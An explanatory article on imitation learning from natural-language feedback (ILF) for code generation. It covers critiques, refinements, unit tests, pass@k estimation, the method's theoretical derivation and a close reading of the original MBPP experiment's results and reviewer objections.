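# Imitation learning from natural-language feedback on generated code

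## What are critiques, refinements and unit tests in the training of code models?

Imitation learning from natural-language feedback is a method for training language models to write computer programs. When a model writes a program that fails its tests, a person or another model writes a few sentences on what is wrong and how to fix it. A model then rewrites the program using this feedback, and the developers train the original model further on the rewrites that pass. After training, the model writes programs from the task alone, without feedback.

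Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version, Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*. Their journal version, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024), covers both code and text summaries. Both papers call the written comments "feedback", but test results and compiler errors are also feedback, so here a *critique* means written feedback on what is wrong with a particular program and how to fix it. A *refinement* is a new version of the failed program that a person or model writes using the critique. The *base model* writes the first program and is later fine-tuned. The *refiner* (π_Refine in the papers) is a model that writes a refinement from the task, the failed program and the critique.

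### Sampling and fine-tuning

A language model writes a program one token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Running the model again on the same task usually produces a different program, and each program is called a sample. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely token. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's early code model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that for one of their smaller models, a temperature of 0.2 worked best when the model had one attempt at each task, and 0.8 worked best when it had 100 attempts and only one had to succeed. A higher temperature makes the programs worse on average, but it also makes them more varied, so a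 large set is more likely to include a good one.

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Here an example is a pair, a task description $t$ and a target program $x$ made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the target more probable. In symbols, it lowers the loss

$$-\log \pi_\theta(x \mid t) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid t, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

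where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. Nothing in this formula depends on who wrote $x$. Developers can take the targets from a textbook, from a refiner or from the model itself, and much of the argument about ILF comes down to whether its targets are better than the others.

The main alternative source of fine-tuning targets is the model itself. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, developers sample many programs from a model, discard those that fail the tests and fine-tune the model on the rest, without using critiques. These targets are *on-policy data*, meaning text sampled from the model being trained. Refinements are close to on-policy data because they start from the base model's own program, but the refiner produces the final text.

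### Unit tests and MBPP

A *unit test* runs a program on a given input and checks that it returns the expected output. Researchers used to score generated code by its textual overlap with a known answer, but this works badly because two programs can have almost no lines in common and still compute the same thing. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI computed BLEU, a standard overlap score, for correct and incorrect Codex programs and found that the two groups had largely overlapping scores. Unit tests avoid this problem because they check the program's output instead of its text.

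The tests in the ILF experiments come from MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python tasks built at Google. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as Mostly Basic Programming Problems, though the ILF papers write "Python" for "Programming". Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python wrote a description of each task, usually a single sentence, along with three unit tests and a *reference solution*, a correct program that passes all three. The median reference solution is five lines long. When the Google team tagged 100 random tasks, 58% were mathematical and 43% involved lists; some were both. Fine-tuning on a small set of 374 tasks raised the share of tasks solved by about 10 percentage points for most of the team's models.

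Some MBPP descriptions are too vague to solve from the words alone. One asks only for a function that counts the squares in a rectangle. The Google team checked and edited 426 of the tasks by hand, and on 100 tasks that exist in both forms, their largest model solved 63% before the edits and 79% after. A fair share of the failures on MBPP therefore come from bad wording rather than bad programming, and a critic who has read the tests can supply the missing requirement. Chen and colleagues at New York University reduced the ambiguity by adding one of the three tests to the task description, as a worked example of input and output, and hid the other two from the model. With only three tests per task, a wrong program can sometimes pass them all.

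### Measuring success with pass@k

The usual score is *pass@k*, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes every test. The obvious way to measure it is to draw $k$ programs and look, but a single draw is noisy. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI instead draw a larger number $n$ of programs per task, count the number $c$ that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

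The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ programs out of $n$, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. One minus the ratio is the share of picks with at least one success, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that share over the tasks.

If 6 of a task's 30 samples pass, the formula gives $1 - 24/30$, or 20%, for $k=1$. For $k=10$, there are 30,045,015 possible sets of ten samples, and 1,961,256 of them contain only failures, so pass@10 is $1 - 0.065$, about 93%.

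The counting formula gives an unbiased estimate of success, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches it. Plugging the measured pass rate $\hat p$, here 20%, into $1-(1-\hat p)^k$ skips the counting and gives 89%, but this shortcut underestimates success on average. Because $(1-p)^k$ is convex, chance errors in $\hat p$ raise its average, which lowers the average estimate.

Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@10. A model that solves every task one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of about 90%, while one that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 20% on both. Codex was closer to the first. It solved 28.8% of HumanEval's 164 hand-written problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The higher figure overstates how well a model performs in ordinary use, because it assumes that someone has tests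 to pick out the working program, whereas a user who takes the first suggestion gets a correct program only at the pass@1 rate.

### A critique and its refinement

One MBPP task asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The description comes with an example: for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7 the answer is 37. Chen and colleagues at New York University print this faulty attempt:

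```python
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The program sorts the list and adds up the first three entries. This gives the right answer on the example, where 7 + 10 + 20 = 37, but fails when the list contains a zero or a negative number. Given −4, 0, 5, 6, 9, it returns 1 instead of the correct answer, 20.

The human critique points out that the code takes the three smallest numbers when the task wants the three smallest *positive* ones, and adds: "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." The refinement keeps the original program and inserts one line ahead of the sort:

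```python
    lst = [x for x in lst if x > 0]
```

That line drops everything that is not above zero, and the rest of the program then does its job.

Chen and colleagues asked annotators to explain in one to four sentences what was wrong with a program and how to fix it, without writing whole lines of code. Their instructions give the example of a program that returns the smallest items of a list when it should return the largest. Naming the correct library function was not enough, because that would leave the fault unexplained, and annotators could not paste in the corrected line. When they wrote refinements themselves, they had to copy the failed program and change as little as possible.

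### What each signal tells the model

The same task can supply three quite different training signals. A reference solution is a complete correct program, so it gives the model a target for every token, but it isn't based on the model's own attempt. The attempt above was one line short of correct. A reference solution might use a different method, in which case fine-tuning on it would also push the model away from its sort-and-add approach, which had nothing wrong with it.

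A pass/fail result does concern the model's own attempt, but it carries at most one bit of information. The program above gets the same result as a program that returns 0 for every list, because both fail. If all 30 samples for a hard task fail, the results give no basis for preferring one sample over another, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no programs to train on.

A critique shows the model's trainers which part of the task the program missed. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) place written feedback between scores and full demonstrations because it holds more information than a score and takes less work to produce than a demonstration. The example above supports the first claim. The second is plausible but less certain. Chen and colleagues at New York University also make it, but as a stated assumption,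 reasoning that a repair may also require restructuring code, reading documentation and testing. Their annotators wrote the critique and the repair as one job, so the average time they report does not separate the two.

Critiques also have drawbacks. They are not programs, so a refiner must turn them into code before they can serve as the target $x$ in the loss above, and the refiner must be good enough to follow them. Critiques can also be wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, ranks training methods by how much of the written critique they preserve. It puts training on whole critiques at the high end of this ranking, but warns that models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones. ILF has some protection against wrong critiques because it discards refinements that fail the tests.

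### Where the idea came from

People corrected code models in plain English before anyone trained models on the corrections. In the MBPP paper, Austin and colleagues had participants help the largest model, with 137 billion parameters, on 50 of the edited tasks by giving up to four one-sentence hints per task. Hints could name variables but could not contain large pieces of code. The model solved 30% of the tasks unaided, 55% after one hint and over 65% after four. Fifty tasks is a small sample, but a 25-point gain from one hint is hard to attribute to chance. One hint also helped more than letting the model try five times. Some hints fixed slips such as a missing import. Others supplied a requirement that was in the tests but not in the description. For example, one task was to find the most common words, but the tests required only the top four, in descending order. The model had those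 tests in its prompt but had not used them.

The ILF papers cite a second work, *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022), as evidence that feedback helps at inference time, when the finished model is in use. *CodeGen* released the open family of code models from which ILF later took its base model, and tested them on 115 problems, each divided into three or more steps. The version with 6.1 billion parameters passed 43.5% of the time when it received the steps one by one, against 28.5% when it received them all at once. This supports the claim less directly than the citation suggests, because each step is a further piece of the specification, written in advance, and nobody looks at the model's code and says what is wrong with it. The result shows that CodeGen follows instructions better in small portions, but leaves open whether it can use a critique.

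In both cases the help vanished with the conversation. The next user, with the same kind of task, would meet the same mistakes.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, brought critiques into training, though for summaries of Reddit posts and not yet for code. They wanted an alternative to the usual method of having people pick the better of two outputs, because each comparison yields little information. They wrote critiques of 100 model-written summaries themselves, sampled 20 refinements of each from a large GPT-3-based model, chose one of the 20, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen refinements. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time. Against a model fine-tuned on the uncorrected summaries, the win rate was 57%, with a standard error of 5 points, which is encouraging but close to chance. In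 a side experiment relevant to choosing a refiner, GPT-3 models of different sizes were asked to delete particular offensive words from a sentence. The largest got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, the next size down 8.7%, and the two smallest about 1%.

The weak point was the choice among the 20 refinements. A summary has no unit tests, so Scheurer and colleagues used an embedding model (a model that turns texts into comparable lists of numbers) to pick the refinement most similar to the critique, reasoning that a critique often describes what the better text would look like. This is a rough proxy, and they listed code generation as one direction for future work. In 2023 much the same team published two papers. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* stayed with summaries and drew its critiques from many annotators, while the ILF paper on code chose refinements by running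 the program instead of using the similarity score.

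## How does fine-tuning on critique-guided refinements work, and what does it optimise?

One round of ILF starts with a base model, a refiner and a set of tasks with unit tests, and ends with a fine-tuned copy of the base model. Chen and colleagues at New York University give it as a short algorithm:

1. The base model writes programs for each task. In symbols, $x_0 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid t)$, where $t$ is the task description and $\sim$ means "is a sample from".
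2. The developers run the unit tests and keep only the programs that fail.
3. People read each failed program alongside its task and tests, and write a critique $f$.
4. The refiner takes the task, the failed program and the critique, and writes refinements $x_1 \sim \pi_{\text{Refine}}(\cdot \mid t, x_0, f)$. The developers run the tests again and keep only the refinements that pass.
5. The developers fine-tune the base model on the pairs $(t, x_1)$.

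In the paper's illustration, the task is to return the sum of every other element of a list, starting with index 0. The base model writes `return sum(lst)`, which adds up the whole list. The critic points this out and suggests slicing the list in steps of two. The refiner changes the line to `return sum(lst[::2])`, and the tests pass. The training pair is the original task description and the corrected function.

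That pair leaves out the failed program and the critique. The refiner needs both as input, but the final model gets only the task description, both during training and in use, because its users won't have a critique available. In the MBPP experiment, the refiner and the final model started as copies of the same network and differed only in this training.

Leaving the critique in the prompt during training can fail to improve the model's first attempts. Song and colleagues tested this on three kinds of reasoning puzzle, using reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more probable) on conversations in which the model answered, received a critique and answered again. On two of the puzzles, the model's first answers were no better than after training without critiques (35% against 37% correct on one, and about 38% either way on the other). On the third, 95% of first answers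 were correct, against 13% after training without critiques. When Song and colleagues instead trained the model to give its revised answers straight from the original question, much as ILF does, it got 80%, 83% and 98% of first answers right.

The final model therefore learns from a critique only what shows up in the code. If a critic explains a general rule and the refiner applies it in one line, the model is trained on that line but not on the explanation. The loss also does not directly lower the probability of the failed program. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, gives a reason to leave failures out of training. The logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so a loss that lowers the probability of failures can severely degrade the model, whereas training on successes alone is stable.

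### The target distribution

Chen and colleagues justify the procedure by starting from an ideal distribution over programs, $\pi^*_t$, which the model should match on every task:

$$\pi^*_t(x) \propto \exp(\beta R(x,t)).$$

$R$ is the reward, which for code is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. A larger $\beta$ makes high-reward programs more probable under the target distribution. With a pass/fail reward, each passing program is $e^\beta$ times as probable as each failing one.

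The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model is from this target:

$$\text{KL}(\pi^*_t, \pi_\theta) = \sum_x \pi^*_t(x)\log \pi^*_t(x) - \sum_x \pi^*_t(x)\log \pi_\theta(x \mid t).$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the first sum, because $\theta$ does not appear in it. Minimising the divergence therefore means minimising the second term, including its minus sign. This term is the cross-entropy, the ordinary fine-tuning loss averaged over programs drawn from the target. If the developers could draw programs from $\pi^*_t$, they could fine-tune on them directly.

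Chen and colleagues see an advantage over reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, a model can get the maximum reward by writing the same correct program every time, while this divergence penalises it for assigning low probability to any program that the target makes probable. In the MBPP experiment, though, they picked one passing refinement per task at random, so the training data contained only one program for each task.

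Taken literally, the target is also an odd thing to aim for. It covers every string of tokens, and almost all of them fail. With no limit on length, the failing strings have infinite total weight, so the formula does not define a distribution. With a limit, $\beta$ must be large for passing strings to make up much of the target. If one string in a million passed, $\beta$ would need to be about 14 for them to make up half of it, and far fewer than one in a million pass. As $\beta$ grows, the target approaches an equal probability for every passing string, but most of those are short solutions padded with comments full of random tokens, which nobody wants a model to write.

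### Importance sampling and the proposal

Nobody can draw programs from $\pi^*_t$ directly, so Chen and colleagues turn to importance sampling. This means drawing from an easier distribution, called the proposal $q_t$, and correcting for the difference with weights:

$$\sum_x \pi^*_t(x) \log \pi_\theta(x \mid t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_t}\left[\frac{\pi^*_t(x)}{q_t(x)} \log \pi_\theta(x \mid t)\right].$$

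If the target gives two programs equal probability but the proposal produces the first four times as often, the first gets a quarter of the second's weight, which cancels the imbalance. The method is exact on average as long as the proposal gives some probability to every program the target can produce. It needs fewer samples when the proposal is closer to the target.

ILF's proposal multiplies together the sampling steps of the algorithm. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a factor that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, it is

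$$q_t(x_1) \propto \sum_{x_0, f} \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid t)\, \mathbf{1}[x_0 \text{ fails}]\; p_F(f \mid t, x_0)\; \pi_{\text{Refine}}(x_1 \mid t, x_0, f)\, \mathbf{1}[x_1 \text{ passes}].$$

Here $p_F$ is the probability that a person who reads the failed program writes critique $f$. The sum runs over all failed programs and critiques that could have led to the same refinement. Summaries have no unit tests, so the summarisation version of the method drops both filters and treats every first draft as improvable.

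Chen and colleagues point out that this proposal must put more probability on passing programs than the base model does. This follows entirely from the last factor, which removes every program that fails. It would also hold for a refiner that made random edits, provided that some of the edited programs passed. A good critique can change how many attempts it takes to get a passing program, and which passing programs come out.

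### What is left in practice

Applying the weights exactly requires the value of $q_t(x_1)$ for each refinement. Computing it means adding up probabilities over every failed program the base model might have written and every critique a person might have written about it, and nobody has a formula for the probability that a person writes a given critique. The paper therefore assumes that $q_t$ is roughly constant across its samples, and cites the high quality of human feedback as the reason.

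That reason supports a different assumption, that the numerator $\pi^*_t$ is similar across refinements, because good critiques make the refinements similarly good. The denominator is how often the procedure produces a given refinement, which can differ greatly between equally correct refinements. For example, a refiner might write `sum(lst[::2])` in nine samples out of ten and a loop with a counter in the tenth.

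With $q_t$ treated as constant, only the rewards matter. For $N$ refinements of one task, the weights become

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(\beta R_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\beta R_j)}.$$

Only refinements that pass their tests are kept, so each has a reward of 1 and a weight of $1/N$, and $\beta$ cancels. Training then minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(x_1 \mid t)$ over these refinements, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

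In the summarisation version, $\beta$ still affects how refinements are weighted, because their rewards vary. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* defines the reward as the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a refinement incorporates the critique. Letting $\beta$ go to infinity puts all the weight on the highest-scoring of five refinements.

Without the weights, fine-tuning moves the model towards $q_t$, the distribution of refinements that the refiner writes and the tests accept, instead of towards $\pi^*_t$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* likewise describes filtered fine-tuning in general as minimising the cross-entropy between the model and its data source reweighted by reward. The change of target is probably an improvement for ILF, because refinements are edits of programs that the base model wrote and so look like normal code, unlike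 most programs in the literal target $\pi^*_t$.

A reviewer of the journal version complained that the mathematics was "not very related to the method", according to *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses*, an unsigned draft of the authors' replies. The reviewer said that importance sampling requires dividing by $q_t$, which is intractable, and that the method never does this. The authors replied that they had mistakenly deleted a passage explaining the approximation, and they then added the constant-density argument to the published paper. The same argument appears in their 2023 summarisation paper, which supports their account. But it answers the objection only by assuming away the quantity the reviewer said was missing. The published paper more or less concedes this when it calls the final objective supervised learning and adds that language feedback "simply allows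 us easier access to these refinements".

The weights were easier to compute than this exchange suggests. By the time the refiner runs, the developers already have a particular failed program and critique. They can divide by $\pi_{\text{Refine}}(x_1 \mid t, x_0, f)$, the probability of the refinement given the task and those two texts, instead of summing over all possible failed programs and critiques. Anyone running an open model can read off this probability. The correction is still exact on average, up to a constant factor, provided the refiner gives some probability to every program in the target distribution.

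Song and colleagues use a weight of this kind and have one model both answer and revise. The weight for a whole text is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 0.95, a 200-token program has a weight of about 0.000035, and a few samples with large weights dominate training. In Song and colleagues' experiments on puzzles and maths problems, training was unstable even with capped weights and worked better without any. Chen and colleagues were probably right to ignore the weights, although they don't give this reason.

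### The relation to rejection-sampling fine-tuning

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics, writes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as the ordinary loss on the model's own samples, multiplied by 1 if the answer is correct and by 0 if it is not. For code, this makes the proposal

$$q^{\text{RS}}_t(x) \propto \pi_\theta(x \mid t)\, \mathbf{1}[x \text{ passes}].$$

The loss is the same as ILF's, and only the proposal distribution differs. In ILF, a refiner uses a critique of a failed program to write the final program. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training AI agents, reports that methods which filter samples and then fine-tune tend to do worse than full reinforcement learning.

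Changing the proposal distribution matters most on hard tasks, where rejection sampling can leave nothing to train on. If the base model solves a task 1% of the time, there is a 74% chance that 30 samples will contain no success. ILF can still get a training example from such a task. The MBPP experiment used only tasks with no success in 30 samples, and about one in five of the refiner's attempts passed. However, the formulas leave out cost, and further samples are much cheaper than human critiques.

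Both methods also discard failures at the final stage. Song and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct revisions alone with a version that subtracts the average reward of the model's first attempts from each revision's reward. The second version, which gives failed revisions a negative weight, worked better. When every first attempt at a task fails, the average is zero and the two updates are identical, so ILF is at no disadvantage until the model begins to succeed.

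### The Bayesian reading

The summarisation paper also derives ILF as a form of Bayesian inference, and this version avoids the odd target. It starts from the probability that the model's output is good, which for code is the pass rate. For any proposal $q$ that contains only passing programs,

$$\log(\text{pass rate}) \geq -\text{KL}(q, \pi_\theta).$$

This holds because the pass rate is at least the average of $\pi_\theta/q$ over samples from $q$, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

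The derivation then uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates two steps. The first improves $q$ while the model stays fixed, and the second fine-tunes the model on samples from $q$, as in the last line of the algorithm. The exact solution to the first step is the base model's distribution restricted to passing programs, and with this $q$ the inequality becomes an equality. A solution stuffed with random comments stays improbable under this distribution, which is also the rejection-sampling proposal.

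ILF uses refinements instead. The informal argument is that the first draft is already reasonable and the critique is informative, so the refinement should be better than the draft. By the measure in the inequality, refinements are never closer to the base model than its own correct programs are, but they are useful when the base model writes too few correct programs to collect.

The inequality also guarantees that if fine-tuning brings the divergence on a task down to 0.7, the model passes at least about half the time. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following work by Qin and Springenberg, proves a related bound on the expected reward itself. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that this bound loosens as the model moves away from the distribution that supplied its data. Qin and Springenberg address this by bringing back importance weights but limiting them to between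 0.2 and 1.8.

These guarantees cover only the tasks in the training set, and a model could satisfy them by memorising the refinements. Experiments are needed to show whether ILF helps with new tasks.

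## What did the original experiment on MBPP find?

Chen and colleagues at New York University ran one round of ILF on MBPP and scored the resulting model on 100 tasks held out from training. Fine-tuning on 78 refinements raised the share of correct first attempts from 26% to 36%. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions to the same 78 tasks gave 22%, and fine-tuning on human-written repairs gave 33%. The gain over the model before fine-tuning is probably real, but the lead over human repairs is too small to establish with 100 tasks.

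### The models and the split

The base model was CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, which has 6.1 billion parameters. Its developers trained it first on general text, then on code in several languages and finally on Python. Chen and colleagues picked it because its weights are public, they could fine-tune it on a single server, and it scored about as well as the version of Codex with 12 billion parameters. A second copy of the model became the refiner.

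MBPP comes with its own division into training and test tasks. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a division by task number, so that more of the tasks could go into training the final model:

- Tasks 11–110 are the test set, and all 100 of them count.
- Tasks 111–310 supply training data for the refiner, but only where the base model had failed every time.
- Tasks 311–974 supply the refinements for training the final model, again only where the base model had failed every time.

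The experiment left out tasks 1–10, which MBPP reserves for prompt examples. Keeping the easy tasks in the test set matters because the base model would score zero on a test set made up only of its failures, and almost any change would then look like progress.

At every stage, the models generated 30 programs per task at a temperature of 0.8, and both pass@1 and pass@10 were calculated from those programs. That temperature suits pass@10 better than pass@1, so the pass@1 scores are probably lower than each model could have reached.

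### How 974 tasks became 78 training programs

The base model first attempted all 974 tasks, with a pass@1 of 31% and a pass@10 of 63%. It solved 67% of the tasks at least once in 30 tries, and the annotators worked only on the remaining tasks, about 321 in total.

For each task, an annotator looked at up to ten failed programs, picked one that seemed easy to fix, wrote a critique of it and then repaired it. The annotator could skip the task if all the programs needed extensive correction. Chen and colleagues kept an annotation only if the repaired program passed every test, they judged the critique correct after reading it, and the repair was small. They measured its size by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, and capped it at half the length of the longer program. This left 195 sets of failed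 program, critique and human refinement, covering about 61% of the 321 tasks.

The remaining tasks were hard for the base model, but for each one, at least one of the model's failed programs was close to correct. The experiment therefore tests ILF on nearly correct programs and doesn't show how well ILF works on programs that need a complete rewrite.

Of the 195 annotated tasks, 44 were in the range for training the refiner and 128 were in the range for training the final model. ILF did not train on the other 23, which presumably belong to tasks 1–110, since the annotators covered every part of the dataset.

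The base model was bad at using critiques. Prompted with one worked example, a failed program and that program's critique, it wrote a passing refinement only 2% of the time. After fine-tuning on the 44 human examples, 19% of its refinements on the 128 tasks passed. Its pass@10 was 47%, and it solved 61% of the tasks at least once in 30 tries. This rise with more samples suggests that sampling further would have solved more tasks from the same critiques, with no extra human work.

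Chen and colleagues print these figures beside a column of zeros for the untrained base model. According to *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses*, one reviewer called this table "particularly unfortunate" because the zeros follow from how the authors selected the tasks. Chen and colleagues responded by adding a note to the caption. The reviewer was right that the zeros exaggerate the refiner's advantage. The base model could have failed some tasks 30 times in a row by bad luck, so a fresh set of 30 samples would probably have solved a few of them.

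Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the final model on 78 programs, one passing refinement for each task that the refiner had solved.

The reported number of critiques behind ILF is 122, of which 44 were used to train the refiner and 78 led to the final training programs. This omits the 50 critiques for which every refinement failed. People had to write those too, and nobody could have known beforehand which would go unused, so the fair count is 172. The difference matters somewhat because the 122 critiques are compared with model-written critiques of 50, 100 and 200 tasks, and a low count makes the human critiques look more efficient.

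### The scores

Chen and colleagues trained several comparison models from the same base model. The models trained on human refinements and on reference solutions used the same 78 tasks as ILF, so they differ from it only in who wrote the programs. The journal version adds two ILF runs in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was prompted to write the refinements.

| Fine-tuning data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
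| None (untrained base model) | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human-written refinements | 33% | 68% |
| ILF, fine-tuned CodeGen refiner | 36% | 68% |
| ILF, prompted GPT-3.5 refiner | 34% | 68% |
| ILF, prompted GPT-4 refiner | 32% | 65% |

In two further runs, an older OpenAI model wrote the critiques as well as the refinements, and neither run beat the untrained model on pass@1.

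For every method except ILF, Chen and colleagues tried three learning rates (how far each update moves the parameters), three batch sizes (32, 64 or 128 examples per update) and one, two or five passes through the data, and kept the combination that worked best on tasks 111–310. With 78 examples, these settings allow only one to fifteen updates in total. The refiner had already trained on some of the tasks used for this search, so for ILF they used the settings that worked best for training on reference solutions. This probably put ILF at a slight disadvantage, since every other method had settings chosen for its own data.

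Some of the 10-point gain in pass@1, measured at a temperature of 0.8, may not reflect better programming. Fine-tuning on a small, clean set of programs may make a model more confident, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, and a lower temperature raises pass@1 without the model learning anything about programming. Scoring each model at its own best temperature would have shown how much of the gain this accounts for. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because a model that had only become more confident would write less varied programs and should do worse with ten attempts, whereas ILF raised pass@10 by 9 points.

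Fine-tuning on reference solutions lowered pass@1 by 4 points and raised pass@10 by 4 points. Chen and colleagues don't consider the difference significant, and they suspect that the reference solutions differ too much from the base model's own code. Fine-tuning had helped most of the Google team's models, but those had 374 tasks to learn from. A baseline trained on 78 reference solutions is a poor estimate of what a developer could achieve with all of MBPP, which has reference solutions for all 664 tasks in the training range.

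### Why the two versions of the paper report different gains

In the preprint's abstract, Chen and colleagues report a gain of 38% in relative terms and 10 points in absolute terms, from 26% to 36%. In the abstract of the journal version, they write that ILF improves the model's pass@1 "from 22% to 36%". Both statements are based on the same scores, but they compare the 36% with different baselines.

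The preprint's results table labels the untrained model as the baseline and groups the reference solutions with the human refinements as gold standards, meaning data better than one can normally expect to have. After a reviewer complained that the natural baseline was ordinary fine-tuning, not the untrained model, the journal version made the reference solutions the baseline and kept only the human refinements as a gold standard.

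The new headline figure is less helpful than the old one. The model started at 26% and fell to 22% after a different kind of training made it slightly worse, but most readers will take "from 22%" to mean that it started there. The reviewer had suggested "from 26% to 36% pass@1 rate", which is clear and accurate. The reviewer's complaint was mainly about the comparison with human-written refinements, where the gain is from 33% to 36%, and neither abstract gives those numbers. Readers may still find both headline figures, because at least one online listing of the journal paper carries the older abstract, in which Chen and colleagues give the 10-point figure.

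### How precise the scores are

Chen and colleagues report one score per method, without error bars, so a reader has to work out the uncertainty. A pass@1 score here is the average of 100 pass rates, one for each test task. If $s$ is the standard deviation of these 100 numbers, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{100}} = \frac{s}{10}.$$

For a given average, $s$ is largest when the model either always or never solves each task. With an average of 36%, that gives $s = \sqrt{0.36 \times 0.64} = 0.48$ and a standard error of 4.8 points. ILF's pass@10 of 68% implies that the model almost never solves about a third of the tasks, so its successes must come from the other two thirds. The smallest possible $s$ comes from an equal pass rate on all of those, about 53%, which gives $s = 0.25$. The standard error of ILF's score is therefore between 2.5 and 4.8 points, and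 a 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction.

The base model scored 31% on all of MBPP but 26% on the 100 test tasks, so the choice of tasks alone changed its score by 5 percentage points.

Comparisons between two models are more precise than the single scores suggest, because both models face the same tasks. A task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels when one subtracts the scores task by task. The standard error of the gap is then $s_d/10$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-task differences. The results table has only averages, so we can only try plausible values of $s_d$. If $s_d$ is 0.2, the standard error of the gap is 2 points. ILF's 3-point lead over human refinements would then be 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 7. Even if $s_d$ is 0.3, the 10-point gain over the untrained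 model would be more than three standard errors. A much larger $s_d$ is unlikely, because two copies of one network that differ by at most fifteen updates probably succeed and fail on many of the same tasks.

All this concerns how far the result carries over to other tasks of the same kind. On these 100 tasks, the only noise comes from drawing 30 programs per task, and it adds at most about 1 point to the standard error of a gap. So Chen and colleagues' ILF model probably did do better on the test set than their human-refinement model. This doesn't show that ILF is the better method, because a second training run, with another random choice among the passing refinements and the examples in another order, would have produced a different model, and without repeated runs we can't tell how different.

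Some later papers do better on this point. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a study of small code models, reports all its main results as averages over five runs, with standard deviations. The score of one unchanged model with 3 billion parameters varied by 1.3 percentage points from run to run on 427 MBPP tasks. Retraining the model each time would add more variation.

Small differences in pass@10 are even less reliable. Most tasks have a pass@10 near 0% or 100%, which pushes the standard error close to its maximum, about 4.7 points at a score of 68%. ILF's 5-point lead over reference solutions could easily be chance, and it has no lead over human refinements.

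### Did ILF win by using more human data?

In the most serious objection in the reviews, the reviewer pointed out that ILF used human critiques as well as human refinements, which were needed to train the refiner, while the closest competing method used only refinements. On this reading, the main result for code is an improvement from 33/68 to 36/68 (pass@1/pass@10) "using strictly more data", which does not show that critiques are a more efficient use of people's time. The objection bears directly on Chen and colleagues' claim in the abstract that ILF is more effective and more sample-efficient than training on demonstrations alone.

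The counts support the reviewer. ILF drew on 172 critiques and 44 human refinements, while the rival model trained on 78 human refinements. The rival could also have trained on more data. Chen and colleagues kept a critique only when the annotator's own repair passed the tests, so they had a working human refinement for all 128 tasks in the training range. They used 78 of these to match the tasks that the refiner had solved. Matching the tasks is the right way to compare whose programs make better training data, one for one. But to test how best to use the annotators' time, they should have trained the rival on all 128. The gap was 3 points, and the 50 extra examples might well have closed it.

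*"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses* contains a draft of the authors' reply, in which they made two points. The first was that human refinements are too expensive to collect in practice, so a model trained on them is a gold standard to aim for rather than a baseline to beat. That may be true in general, but this experiment can't show it because the annotators wrote critiques and refinements together.

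ILF also does not need a refiner trained on human refinements. The researchers had trained their own only because they lacked the computing power for larger models and OpenAI limited how often they could query Codex. To show that a general-purpose model would do, they ran ILF again with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as refiners, giving each two worked examples in its prompt and no training. The final models scored 34/68 with GPT-3.5 as the refiner and 32/65 with GPT-4.

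These runs answer the narrower form of the objection. Without the 44 training examples, ILF still performed about as well as human refinements and scored 6 to 8 points higher than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues write that their own refiner "still yields the strongest results", but the differences among 36%, 34% and 32% are too small to rank the three. GPT-4 gave no visible advantage as a refiner, although it is far more capable than CodeGen, possibly because the unit tests had already removed the bad refinements from all three sources. Chen and colleagues don't report how many refinements from each OpenAI model passed, so the training sets may also have differed in size.

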